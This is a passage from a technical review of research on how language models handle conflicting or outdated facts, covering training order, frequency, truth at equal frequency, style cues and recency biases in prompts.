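The classification also obscures one error that the port authority questions would reveal. If a model answers a question about 2014 with the person who held the post at the model's cutoff, and that person has since been replaced, the answer goes into a leftover class with invented names. That class contains 12,473 of the 21,066 answers, so the published counts can't show how often models name the holder at their cutoff regardless of the date in the question.

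Elbadry and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to detect whether the correct holder took over after the cutoff. Such changes appear mostly in questions about later years, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the year in the question. The researchers therefore restricted the probes to questions about years after the cutoff. Given one changed and one unchanged fact, the probes still scored the changed one higher 83% to 95% of the time.

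Elbadry and colleagues then gave pairs of models identical questions about facts that changed between the two models' cutoffs. In every pair, the probe for the model with the earlier cutoff gave the higher score at least 97.5% of the time. They conclude that the probes detect something about each model's knowledge, not a property of the question.

That doesn't quite follow, because each model had its own probe, fitted to its own labels. Two probes that had only learned which questions tend to be out of date for their own model would also give different scores to the same question. The researchers held out a fifth of the dataset but compared one pair of models on 985 questions, which is more than that fifth, so the probes had probably trained on some of them. Removing a related direction from Llama 2's activations changed none of 300 answers, so there is little reason to think the model relies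 on that direction.

### Which year a model treats as the present

A question without a date, such as "Who chairs the port authority?", is about the present, so answering it requires an estimate of the current year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured this estimate in two ways: by asking for the year directly, in ten wordings, and by testing verb tense. After "In 1960 there", a model should predict "was", and after the same phrase with a future year, it should predict "will". The year implied by tense is the first one for which present and future verbs are together more probable than past verbs.

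In 13 models that had completed only pretraining, the year implied by tense was within 0.85 years of the cutoff on average. This may not reflect knowledge of the present, because counting verbs in the training text gives similar results. For OLMo 2, van Adrichem and colleagues counted which verbs followed the exact phrase "In [year] there" in samples of that text. The counts implied 2020 for the first stage of pretraining and 2024 for the second. The tense used by the 7-billion-parameter model implied 2022 after the first stage and 2024 after the second.

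Before instruction training, OLMo 2 gave years averaging between 2011 and 2016 when asked directly, although its training text ran to 2023. After instruction training, it answered 2023 for every wording of the question. The most common year in the phrase "In [year]" was 2008 or 2010 in the pretraining text and 2023 in the instruction examples. Shifting every year in those examples by a fixed amount moved the model's stated year by almost exactly that amount.

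The years in the instruction examples therefore affect the answer, but this could be because 2023 was common in those examples or because the examples came last. Across all the training text, the most common year would presumably be near 2008, since pretraining uses far more text than instruction tuning.

The two estimates also respond differently to new information. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned a small OLMo 2 model on examples that stated the current year at the start of the prompt, then tested it with 351 different years. It repeated the stated year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses changed at that year only 1.7% of the time. The best of nine other models, Qwen3.5-27B, changed tense at the stated year for 53.3% of the years. A tester who writes "The current year is 2026" in a prompt therefore can't assume that the model will treat 2026 as the present in everything it writes.

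### When in training the model met the fact

If developers shuffle their training text, a fact's date is unrelated to when it appears in training. If they train in stages, more recent facts can also appear later in training. For example, the text in OLMo 2's second stage used the present tense with later years. Based on the counts, this content seems to have helped move the year implied by tense, but we can't tell from them whether its position in training mattered too.

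In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) removed this overlap by controlling the order in which the model learned facts. They took facts about 16,000 historical figures, such as when they were born and what they did, and replaced each name with an arbitrary string such as "sjdhf" so that the model could not use anything from pretraining to identify the person. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another, making five passes through each group's data.

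The researchers then asked about each string in a form that had not appeared in the fine-tuning, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and recorded the activations. For each group they averaged the activations into a single point, its centroid. They subtracted the centroid of the sixth group from that of the first, averaged this difference over several prompts and two separate runs, and measured how far along the resulting direction each centroid lay:

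position of group k = c_k · d, where d is the average of (c_1 − c_6)

The researchers chose the direction to separate the two end groups, so those should lie far apart. But the four middle groups also fell in their training order, which would happen by chance only 1 time in 24. The same direction worked for two further runs with new strings. Even the difference between the fifth and sixth groups put the first four in order, although the differences between neighbouring early groups sometimes did not.

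Averages can differ clearly while individual cases overlap, so the researchers also trained probes to tell whether a person came from the first or the sixth group. Accuracy was above 90% on people not used to train the probes, and about 80% in a version with more natural names, such as "prickly cyan mouse". Accuracy was lower when the two groups came from neighbouring stages. When the researchers mixed all six groups from the start, it fell to 50%, as expected if the probes had been detecting training order.

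#### What else could explain the signal

Examples seen later in training might simply produce larger activations or more confident predictions. To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model in two stages and discarded examples until both groups had the same mix of activation sizes and related statistics. They did the same for measures of confidence in the next token. Balancing lowered the probes' accuracy more than discarding the same number of examples at random did, but at only two of the last ten token positions. Balancing measures based on the model's longer continuations had a more consistent effect, but it was only a few percentage points at most positions.

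The number of exposures can't explain the original order, because every group had the same number. But when one stage made 15 passes through its data instead of five, its centroid moved further towards the recent end. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect that a large enough difference would reverse the order of two stages, so a position on this line could reflect either late training or a lot of training. The signal doesn't require repeated text, since single passes through five times as many different examples gave the same probe accuracy.

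The researchers also tested whether the direction records the first exposure or the latest one. Training on an old group again moved it to the recent end, which suggests the direction records the latest exposure. But they also trained on all six groups mixed together for 30 passes, after which the model had seen every group equally recently and equally often. The probes still distinguished the first group from the sixth about 60% of the time, so the direction doesn't simply reflect the time since the last exposure.

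Fading memory could account for much of this. A model remembers recent and heavily trained material better, and Chang and colleagues found that the gain from each exposure declines over later training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that loss, the penalty for giving the correct token a low probability, doesn't explain the signal. But the statistics they list for balancing omit the loss on the facts themselves, which would most directly measure how well the model remembers them. The trace that remains after mixed training is harder to explain by fading alone.

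#### People and facts about them

These results concern when a person appeared in training, not when a particular fact about them did. In another experiment, every person appeared in both training stages, but with different questions in each. Probes identified a question's stage only about 60% of the time, and the signal disappeared after mixed training.

Facts about who holds an office are more like this second experiment. Text about the port authority may appear throughout training, while only the name of the chair changes. The model would then have much less information about which name it learned last.

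The experiments also do not show that models use training order to choose answers. After further fine-tuning on the task, a model could report which of two training stages a new string came from with 79.8% accuracy, so the information is accessible. But no two stages contradicted each other, and the researchers do not claim that the model uses this information in ordinary answers.

### Varying date, order and frequency separately

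To test whether a model prefers the answer with the latest date, the one that came last in training or the most frequent one, researchers need training text in which these differ. They could invent companies that have each had an earlier and a later chair, and state the dates in every document. For each company, one chair gets 30 documents and the other 10, and all the documents about one chair come before all those about the other in training. The table shows the four combinations of frequency and training order.

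| Company | Chair with more documents | Chair met last in training |
|---|---|---|
| A | Earlier | Earlier |
| B | Earlier | Later |
| C | Later | Earlier |
| D | Later | Later |

The tester then asks who chaired each company on one date in the earlier term and one in the later term. Each of the three rules gives the right answer to exactly half of the eight questions, independently of the others. In practice, the test would need many companies of each kind, with the names swapped in half of them. It would also need unrelated text at the end of training, so that the last few documents don't have an advantage just because the model has had no time to forget them.

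No published study seems to have varied a fact's frequency, date and place in training in this way. Dhingra and colleagues sampled equal numbers of articles from each year and shuffled them, but a player who spent longer at a club would still be mentioned with it more often. Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied order and, in one experiment, the amount of training, but not the dates when facts became true. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) varied how often invented people appeared with particular keywords in 4,000 shuffled sentences. The models' preferences followed the frequencies, though the effect was about ten times as large in a Ministral model as in a Llama model.

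*What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) comes closest to separating date from frequency. It trained eight small models, one for each artificial era, and kept the total support for each answer fixed while varying how that support was spread across the eras. Its measure of time-dependence rose from 0.229 to 0.351 when the support varied by era, but did not rise when every era contained the same even mixture of conflicting evidence. But because each era had its own model, an answer with more support in one era was also more frequent in that model's training text. The experiment also did not vary the order in which the two answers appeared in a single model's training.

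## Training on contradictory answers at equal frequency

In ordinary text, the true answer to a question is usually more common than any particular false one, so a model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its training text will often be right. To find out whether training favours true answers for any other reason, researchers have to write training text with equal numbers of true and false answers.

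In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems with contradictory answers that appeared equally often. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its current version withdraws the first version's main argument for a reason that is relevant to any comparison of true and false answers.

### One problem, two answers

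Krestnikov's main training texts each contain 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Every problem appears once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. In one text the wrong solutions contain random errors, and in another all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem follow the same false rule.

For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. A random error might give 2x + 11. The false rule a(b + c) = ab + c turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5, which gives 2x + 5 as the answer, and it causes the same kind of error in every similar problem.

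The idea behind the two texts was that training compresses data. A model can reproduce thousands of correct solutions by learning a few rules, but it has to memorise random errors one at a time. A consistent false rule is about as easy to learn as the true one. Krestnikov therefore expected training to favour correct answers over random errors, but not over errors that follow a consistent false rule.

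### Why pairwise comparisons mislead

Researchers usually test for this preference by pairing the correct answer with one wrong answer and counting how often the model gives the correct one more probability. This test can favor the correct answer even when the training text contains correct and wrong answers equally often, because a random error can take many forms. A model may learn that half the solutions are wrong without learning which error goes with which problem. It then spreads that half of the probability over all the possible errors.

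If there are N possible errors, a model that copies the training frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.5/N. The correct answer wins every comparison when N is 2 or more, even though the model has no preference for it. Krestnikov calls this mass splitting, and avoids it by adding up the probabilities of all the wrong answers:

summed share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(wrong 1) + … + P(wrong N))

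A model that reproduces the training frequencies has a summed share of exactly 0.5 for any N, so 0.5 is the null value, the score of a model with no preference. The table shows three invented models on a problem with four possible errors.

| Model | P(correct) | P(each wrong answer) | Pair accuracy | Share against one wrong answer | Summed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the frequencies | 0.50 | 0.125 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
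| Favours the correct answer | 0.60 | 0.10 | 100% | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Favours wrong answers | 0.30 | 0.175 | 100% | 0.63 | 0.30 |

Pair accuracy can't distinguish the three models, even though the last one gives 70% of its probability to wrong answers. The summed share can, but it requires a complete list of the possible errors. Krestnikov could make one because a program had generated the errors. Nobody could list everything people get wrong about history or medicine.

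### Random errors and consistent ones

Krestnikov trained small transformers from scratch and tested them on the problems in their training text, where the frequencies are known exactly. Each problem had 12 possible random errors on average. The table gives percentages averaged over four training runs.

| Parameters | Random errors: pair accuracy | Random errors: summed share | False rule: summed share | False rule: summed share, equal lengths |
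|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7 | 18.6 | 43.5 | 46.7 |
| 12 million | 84.1 | 31.6 | 45.8 | 48.3 |
| 26 million | 89.2 | 44.1 | 46.4 | 48.1 |
| 86 million | 87.4 | 59.0 | 48.8 | 49.3 |

At 86 million parameters, pair accuracy is 37.4 points above chance, but the summed share is only 9.0 points above. So the largest of these models favours correct answers over random errors, but only about a quarter as much as the usual test suggests. On a second corpus with a different problem generator, the summed share at that size was almost the same, 59.4%, and the preference already appeared at 12 million parameters.

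At least part of the smaller models' shortfall on the main corpus, which looks like a strong preference for wrong answers, arises because small models put some probability on errors that never appeared in training. The summed share counts all of this probability as wrong. Krestnikov estimated the size of this effect by training models on related problems with no wrong solutions. The 3.5-million-parameter model still gave about 36% of the counted probability to the listed wrong answers, while the 86-million-parameter model gave them 0.3%. The small models could therefore have a small preference for the truth that this measure doesn't detect.

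When the wrong answers followed a consistent false rule, no model favoured the correct answer. Mass splitting can't affect this result because each problem has only one wrong answer. The shares were slightly below 50% mainly because the wrong solutions were 0.58 characters shorter on average, and raw probabilities favour short answers. The shares were closer to 50% among problems whose two solutions had the same length.

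Krestnikov found a similar result with Wikipedia paragraphs. Half of them had their names changed consistently, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models gave the original paragraph a higher probability per token in only 46% to 49% of pairs. This comparison lacks the control for length, but it suggests the result is not limited to mathematics.

#### What the model writes

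The difference between training with random errors and training with a consistent false rule is larger when the model writes its own solution by choosing the most probable token at each step. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of test problems, while those trained with the false rule solved 35.5%.

Mass splitting probably also contributes to this gap, since the correct answer can be the most probable one with much less than half the probability. The gap is therefore poor evidence of a preference for truth. But someone who only reads the model's answers still benefits when its training text contains varied mistakes instead of one repeated mistake.

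#### When wrong answers outnumber correct ones

With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that copied the frequencies would give correct solutions a summed share of 20%. The 86-million-parameter model gave them 36.1%, so it still favoured them more than their frequency alone would predict.

With the false rule, the outcome depended largely on frequency. The smallest model favoured the false answer in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Mass splitting does not affect these pairwise figures because each problem had only one wrong answer.

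### The withdrawn argument

The first version of the preprint relied on an experiment in which a program picked one of N false rules at random for each problem. Each rule was simple, but the model couldn't predict which one applied, so the wrong solutions as a whole were harder to compress. Going from one rule to two raised the smallest model's pair accuracy from 47.0% to 79.1%, which looked like good evidence that compression was responsible.

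The summed share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. With ten rules, pair accuracy reached 90.1% while the summed share fell to 38.7%. Mass splitting had produced the apparent effect. Krestnikov now presents the experiment as a negative control that shows how large a false result the pairwise test can give.

A second experiment used one false rule but varied how much a model had to memorise to follow it. The rule multiplied two numbers correctly and then added an amount from a table with 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. If models avoid errors that take more information to describe, a longer table should increase their preference for correct answers.

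At 86 million parameters, increasing the table from one entry to 64 raised the correct answer's share against the single wrong answer in the training text from 55.6% to 71.8%. Its share against all the wrong answers the table could produce fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. A model that hasn't learned the table spreads probability over its entries, so the rise was again due to mass splitting. Neither experiment supports the claim that compression causes the preference, and Krestnikov keeps that claim only as an interpretation.

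The table with one entry also produced an exception. It adds the same amount every time, so it is a consistent false rule, yet the correct answer's share was above 50% at every model size and reached 62.6% in the smallest. Neither mass splitting nor length can explain this. Krestnikov notes that the rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the later steps correct, but offers no further explanation. If later steps also contained multiplications, correct ones would have outnumbered false ones overall, which might explain the result. Whatever the cause, models can favour correct answers over a consistent false rule.

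### Errors that a model can learn to predict

In a further experiment, Krestnikov kept the same list of possible wrong answers but changed how the program chose among them. The program again added an amount from a table to a correct product, but the table now had ten entries. In the easiest version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the entry. If the entry for 7 were 3, for example, 12 × 17 would become 207 instead of 204. In harder versions, the choice depended on the sum of the last digits of two or three numbers.

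The table shows the summed shares for models with 474 million parameters, tested on new problems with answers of equal length.

| How the program chose the wrong answer | Summed share, % |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9 |
| By a calculation on all the numbers, which the models did not learn | 54.8 |
| By the last digits of three numbers | 48.8 |
| By the last digits of two numbers | 49.2 |
| By the last digit of one number | 43.4 |
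| By one false rule | 49.9 |

The correct answer had the advantage only when the models couldn't predict the error. The difference between random errors and the one-digit rule was similar in models from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. Models of these sizes scored above 96% when trained without errors, so the leak was small.

The meaning of the 43.4% is less clear. A model that had fully learned the one-digit rule and copied the frequencies would have a share of 50%. When Krestnikov compared the correct answer with only the wrong answer that the rule selected, the correct one had 65.1% of the probability. Other wrong answers must therefore have received much of the probability in the 43.4% comparison, which suggests that the models had only partly learned the rule.

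The experiment shows that predictable errors lower the correct answer's share. Krestnikov suggests that the models may have shifted towards the false answers or become less confident in the correct ones. The experiment can't separate these explanations, partly because the corpora contained different problems, so the models may not have learned multiplication equally well.

### Learning whether a text is reliable

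If a false system is as common and as consistent as the true one, swapping the labels "true" and "false" leaves the training text looking much the same. A model could learn both systems but would have little basis for treating either as true. In ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, which may help a model identify the true system.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, use the name Truth Co-occurrence Hypothesis for the idea that claims in the same text tend to be true together or false together. If an article has just called the moon landing a hoax, its next claim may well be that the Earth is flat. A model that detected the first falsehood could predict the second better, so ordinary next-word training would reward it for tracking whether a text is truthful.

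One test of whether falsehoods cluster used a dataset of 71,274 events mentioned in 2,913 news articles, each labeled as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were certainly false. If false events were distributed independently, two events from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time. The actual rate was 0.090%, about twice that.

This is weaker support than it appears, because labels of this kind record whether the text presents an event as having happened. In "The minister did not resign", the resignation is labelled certainly false, but the sentence may be true. The figures therefore show that denials cluster within articles. False claims probably cluster too, but the figures don't show this.

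#### A small model of the process

Ravfogel and colleagues then built training text in which false answers tend to occur together. Each example contains two subjects and an answer for each, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo". With probability ρ both answers are correct, and otherwise both are random draws from all the possible answers, as in "France Lima Japan Oslo".

A model that ignores the first pair can only give the second correct answer its average probability, which is ρ plus a small amount for lucky random draws. A model that notices that "Lima" is wrong can expect a random answer for Japan as well. When there are many possible answers, the average saving from knowing whether the example is truthful is:

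H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The saving is largest when half the examples are true, at 1 bit per example, and falls to about 0.08 bits when 99% are true.

Even so, one-layer transformers trained with ρ = 0.99 learned the distinction. They memorised the correct answers within about 1,000 training steps and at first predicted the memorised answer after both true and false pairs. A probe could separate true examples from false ones only after about 7,500 steps. At about the same time, the models became less confident in the memorised answer after a false pair.

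After reading "France", the network retrieves a signal for "Paris" from its weights and subtracts a signal for the answer in the text. The two signals mostly cancel if the text says "Paris", but leave a remainder if it says "Lima". The network then rescales its activations to a fixed length (a standard step called layer normalisation), which shrinks the evidence for the next answer more when there is a remainder.

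Suppose the evidence for "Tokyo" has a length of 3. Without a remainder, the total length is also 3, and rescaling changes the evidence to 3/3 = 1. With a remainder of length 4 at right angles to the evidence, the total length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and rescaling changes the evidence to 3/5 = 0.6. The network is therefore less confident in "Tokyo" after reading that the capital of France is Lima.

#### Truth or the usual answer

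Ravfogel and colleagues state that "true" in this experiment means the answer that usually accompanies a subject, so a popular misconception would count as true. Even when half the examples are false, the correct answer appears with its subject over 500 times as often as any particular false one, because there are 512 possible answers. The network has learned to detect whether a statement matches the most frequent version, which is the same as detecting truth only if the most frequent version is true.

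Unlike Krestnikov's experiment, this one therefore doesn't test truth at equal frequency. It shows how a model could learn to represent reliability without cues from vocabulary or style, since the false examples use the same words as the true ones.

Larger models show some of the same behaviour. Llama 3 8B gave the correct ending of a factual sentence about 4.6 times more probability after true sentences than after false ones. Across training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, the extra uncertainty caused by false context kept growing after recall of the facts had nearly levelled off, though the two phases overlapped. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that layer normalisation produces the effect in that model, and they present their mechanism as one possible route to it.

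### Style and source as cues

Some surface features of ordinary text also go with reliability. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether models use these features when the facts give no reason to prefer one claim over another. They wrote two contradictory versions of a biography for each of 1,000 invented people, with five texts per version. One version might be written like a newspaper article and the other like a novel. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on both and compared the probabilities it gave to each.

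The model favoured the newspaper version over the novel in 63.9% of comparisons, and over social media posts in 60.7%. It favoured correctly spelled text over misspelled text in 59.5%. It favoured newspapers and scientific reports equally. Each version supplied a single competing answer, so mass splitting is not a concern. The preference for newspapers was no weaker when the test sentences were written like a novel, so a match in style between the training and test text can't explain it. The preference was much stronger for birth dates (80.1%) than for employers (55.0%).

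Li and colleagues suggest that models learn to favour the kinds of text that agree with the rest of their training data. To test this, they added neutral texts that supported either the newspaper or the novel version for some of the people, then measured the preference on different people. With equal support for both versions, the preference almost disappeared. When the novels had nine times as much support, it reversed. The preference for formal writing is therefore learned, and a modest amount of new data can change it, at least during fine-tuning.

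The cue can even be a meaningless string. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people arbitrary aliases. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra", along with questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two random strings, the first if it agreed with the answers and the second if it contradicted them.

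The researchers then trained the model on correct definitions of new aliases, without any questions. It later answered questions about the new people better when their definitions began with the first string. The effect was small, but the strings had no meaning before the experiment, so the model must have learned the difference from how well the definitions beginning with each string had predicted the answers.

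The model can also follow this cue when it is misleading. In a version where the first string was reliable only 95% of the time, the model used the false definitions that began with it more than the true definitions that began with the second string. When each string was right half the time, it made no difference which string a definition began with.

When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a new string than on those with the reliable one. This conflicts with a simple account in which the model trusts the reliable string more. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain the result, although the pattern reversed when they combined the two training stages.

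The cue might also be the writer's identity. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) trained a small transformer on arithmetic by invented agents, some more truthful than others. It then tested the model on agents that had used only some of the operations in the training data. If that data contained a truthful persona, meaning a group of agents who tended to be right, the probability of the correct answer rose with an agent's truthfulness. Without such a group, the results varied widely.

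### Predicting what a model will learn from ordinary text

These experiments suggest that the overall proportion of false statements does not reliably predict what a model will learn. Suppose 1,000 web pages answer a question, 400 of them correctly. If the other 600 give 30 different wrong answers, with 20 pages each, the correct answer is 20 times as common as any wrong one, and a model that copies frequencies will usually produce it when it picks the most probable answer. If all 600 repeat the same misconception, that model will produce the misconception. Krestnikov's results suggest that training might add a modest preference for the correct answer when the wrong answers vary, but little or none when they are all the same.

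The sources of the pages could change either outcome. If the 400 correct pages were encyclopedia entries and the 600 wrong ones were misspelled forum posts, the model might favour the minority. But it would be relying on the pages' style, which would mislead it when a well-edited newspaper made a mistake. To predict what a model will learn about a question, a researcher would therefore have to count each wrong answer separately and record what kind of document it came from.

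The effects are unlikely to be the same size in large general-purpose models. Krestnikov's models were small and trained on little except mathematics, and the experiments on style and source used artificial texts. None of these experiments included later training on human feedback, which made GPT-4 much more accurate on *TruthfulQA*.

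## Repetition and order within the prompt

A tester can repeat, move or delete an answer in a prompt while leaving everything else unchanged. This makes repetition and order much easier to study than frequency in the training data.

### Labels in worked examples

Testers often include worked examples in a prompt to show the model what to do. A prompt for classifying film reviews might contain three reviews labelled "positive", one labelled "negative" and then a new review without a label. The tester usually chose the examples, so their number and order are not evidence of the new review's label. If the examples were a random sample of reviews, a slight lean towards "positive" would be reasonable.

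In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues named three biases that affect such prompts. Majority-label bias favours the label that most of the examples have, and recency bias favours the labels of the last examples. Common-token bias favours labels that are common words in the training text. To correct for all three, they replaced the new review with an input that has no content, such as "N/A", and measured which label the model favoured anyway:

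corrected score = log P(label | examples, review) − log P(label | examples, empty input)

Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.70 for the review and 0.80 for the empty input, and the remaining 0.30 and 0.20 go to "negative". The corrected scores are −0.13 for "positive" and 0.41 for "negative", so the answer changes to "negative". Testers make a similar subtraction in fill-in scoring, but here the baseline prompt also contains the examples, so it reflects their number and order.

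The correction assumes that a model's preference on an empty input carries over to real ones. Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, tested it on eight classification tasks with two Qwen2.5 models. It lowered accuracy in 10 of the 16 combinations of task and model. Average accuracy fell by 1.3 points for the smaller model and rose by 0.8 for the larger one, with changes in individual combinations ranging from −7.7 to +12.8 points. Estimating the preference from a batch of real test inputs worked better, raising the averages by 2.4 and 1.4 points. They also report an "anti-recency bias", in which predictions shifted away from the most recent labels in the prompt.

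Mina, Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Biases, Task Complexity, and Result Intepretability in Large Language Models*, looked for the same biases in ten models from the FLOR, BLOOM and Mistral families. They gave the models multiple-choice science questions and put the correct answer in each position in turn. The models tended to choose the first option, and none favoured the last. The 2021 result concerned the order of worked examples rather than answer options, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other.

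The least accurate models had the strongest preference for the first option. The effect size used to measure this preference compares the first option with the two middle ones, and is 0 for no preference and 1.41 if the model always picks the first. On the easier four-option questions, six models had effect sizes between 0.98 and 1.15 and answered only 28% to 35% correctly, where guessing gives 25%. The other four had effect sizes between 0.04 and 0.15 and answered 66% to 88% correctly. We would expect this pattern if models mostly use position when they can't work out the answer, though the models also differ in other ways.

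Mina and colleagues measured majority-label bias by how strongly the predicted label depended on the majority label among four examples. On a scale from 0 to 1, the results ranged from 0.02 to 0.53. Instruction training weakened the dependence in FLOR and Mistral but strengthened it in BLOOM. The researchers also argue that the order of the options caused some effects that earlier work attributed to common tokens. A label that is both a common word and first in the list would confound word frequency with position.

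### Order without meaning

Worked examples differ in content as well as position, so the last one may influence the answer because it resembles the new review. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, removed meaning altogether. They chose a random token as an anchor, repeated it several times with random tokens in between, and ended the prompt with the anchor. With letters in place of tokens, a short prompt might be:

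A k m p A r t d A s f w A

A model that copies from the prompt might continue with k, r or s, since each followed an earlier A. None of the three is correct, so any consistent difference between their probabilities reflects a preference for a position. In a single prompt, r might be more probable because it is a common token. The researchers therefore drew new random tokens for each of 5,000 prompts and averaged the results, so that every position had the same mix of tokens on average.

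The tests covered four transformers and three recurrent or state-space models. The recurrent and state-space models rely mainly on a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. All seven models gave extra probability to the tokens that had followed the anchor, but they favoured different occurrences. Mistral favoured late ones and Falcon-Mamba early ones. Gemma favoured the middle when there were few repetitions and the end when there were many. No pattern separated the transformers from the other models, so a tester can't assume that a language model, or even a transformer, will favour the most recent candidate.

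In a second experiment, the prompt did have a correct continuation. It contained five short sequences, such as "X A M" and "B A H", separated by 200 random tokens. The anchor A was the same in all five, but the tokens on either side differed. If the prompt ended with "X A", the correct next token was M. Each sequence was the target in turn, so always choosing the token that most recently followed A would be right only one time in five.

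Five of the models usually gave the correct token the highest probability. Mamba and Falcon-Mamba were less reliable, especially for sequences near the end. The tokens from the other four sequences often received some probability too, because they shared the anchor. Bajaj and colleagues summarise the results as weakest for sequences in the middle of the prompt, but also describe several models as simply doing better towards the end.

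Disabling induction heads, the components that copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, reduced the average probability of the tokens after the anchor. In 13 of 16 comparisons, it reduced this probability more than disabling randomly chosen heads did, but the largest difference was only about 0.0002. This supports the view that induction heads contribute to the copying, but it doesn't show that they would change an answer in ordinary text.

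### Streams of updated values

Many practical tasks require the latest of several values, such as a patient's current blood pressure. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested this with streams that repeatedly gave new values to up to 46 categories. A stream might include "visual art: Pollock", then "landform: moraine", and later "visual art: seascape". At the end, the model had to give the latest value for every category.

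In these streams, the last value mentioned for a category is always correct, so a model can answer every question correctly by repeating that value. A high score therefore can't show that the model keeps track of changes, but a low score shows that it did not reliably follow the last-mention rule.

Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates per category, which ranged from 3 to 400. With few updates, most wrong answers were values from just before the final one. With more updates, they came from further back, and with the most updates they included the earliest values as well as words that had never appeared in the stream. Telling the models to ignore earlier values helped only slightly.

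More updates also make the prompt longer. To control for length, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same size and varied how many categories they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly perfect when asked about two categories but scored below 5% when asked about all 46. Length alone can't explain this drop, but stale values may not be the only cause, because listing 46 answers is also harder than listing two for other reasons.

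### Asking for the first value instead

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, used similar streams but asked for either the first or the latest value of each category. A model that always gave the latest value would score 100% when asked for the latest and 0% when asked for the first. They tested 39 models, with 3 to 300 values per category.

| Values per category | First value, average % correct | Latest value, average % correct |
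|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94 | 94 |
| 300 | 25 | 3 |

The equal scores in the first row show that the models were responding to the question, because a fixed preference for one end of the stream would have made the scores unequal. As the number of values grew, accuracy fell faster for the latest value than for the first. All 39 models scored higher overall on first values. People usually show the opposite pattern in comparable experiments, with new associations displacing old ones.

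The rankings of individual models are less trustworthy. The overall score is the area under a model's accuracy curve. GPT-5 and o1 both score 186.4 for first values, but at 300 values GPT-5's accuracy was 38% and o1's was 100%, which should have lowered GPT-5's score by about five points. Several other models also have identical scores.

The model gave no value in 51% of the errors on first values and 43% of those on latest values. In another 46% and 56%, respectively, it gave a value from the right category but the wrong point in the stream. With 200 or more updates, accuracy on latest values tended to be either above 85% or below 5% for a whole session. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that attention settles on either early or late items. Since each session tests all 46 categories together, the model may also have misread the task or failed to complete the list in the low-accuracy sessions.

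### Stale values at equal length

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, separated the effect of updates from that of prompt length more cleanly. They asked for the current value of one variable and added unrelated lines so that prompts with and without updates were equally long. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect when the variable had never changed, but its accuracy fell as the number of outdated values increased. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were outdated values of the right variable, and the other two were values of something else in the prompt.

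Larger models tolerated more updates. With 64 stale values in 320 lines, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o still made errors, but they made none on prompts of the same length without updates. This is good evidence that competition from earlier values caused the errors, because the models had to answer only one question in both cases.

The wrong answers were also concentrated near the end of the stream. With eight stale values, Qwen2.5-7B chose the most recent one in 44% of its stale answers, compared with 12.5% for a random choice among them. Each of GPT-4o's seven errors was one of the two most recent stale values. A model that used recency but couldn't judge it precisely would fail this way. The test doesn't show whether the correct answers also came from using recency. Chattaraj and Raj, by contrast, found that with few updates, wrong answers tended to come from early in the stream.

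The answer format can hide these errors. On a separate test of changing preferences, Qwen2.5-7B had nearly the same accuracy when it wrote its own answers as when it chose from a list. But 82% of its written errors were old preferences, compared with 29% of its multiple-choice errors.

#### Losing a value or failing to choose it

A model that gives a stale value may have lost the current one or failed to select it. To find out which, Guo and colleagues trained probes on the activations just before the answer. When the models gave stale answers, the probes still assigned the current value an average probability of 85% for Qwen2.5-7B and 82% for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 3% to 6% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The activations therefore still contained information about the current value, though this doesn't show that the models were using it.

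They explain the failure with a simplified network that copies each value with a probability equal to its attention weight, the share of attention that the value receives. If s is a value's attention score, then:

P(current) = e^s(current) / (sum of e^s over the current and all stale values)

If the current value scores 2 points higher than every stale value, its term in the sum is e² ≈ 7.4 times as large as each of theirs. The model then copies the current value 65% of the time when there are four stale values, but only 10% of the time when there are 64, although the current value's score hasn't changed.

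But as in mass splitting, each of the 64 stale values has a probability of only 1.4%, so a model that always chose the most probable answer would still be right. The number of stale values therefore can't explain every error by itself. At least one of them must sometimes score higher than the current value. Guo and colleagues show that this can happen with the position encoding many transformers use, which doesn't guarantee that the nearest of several similar items scores highest.

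### When the last mention is wrong

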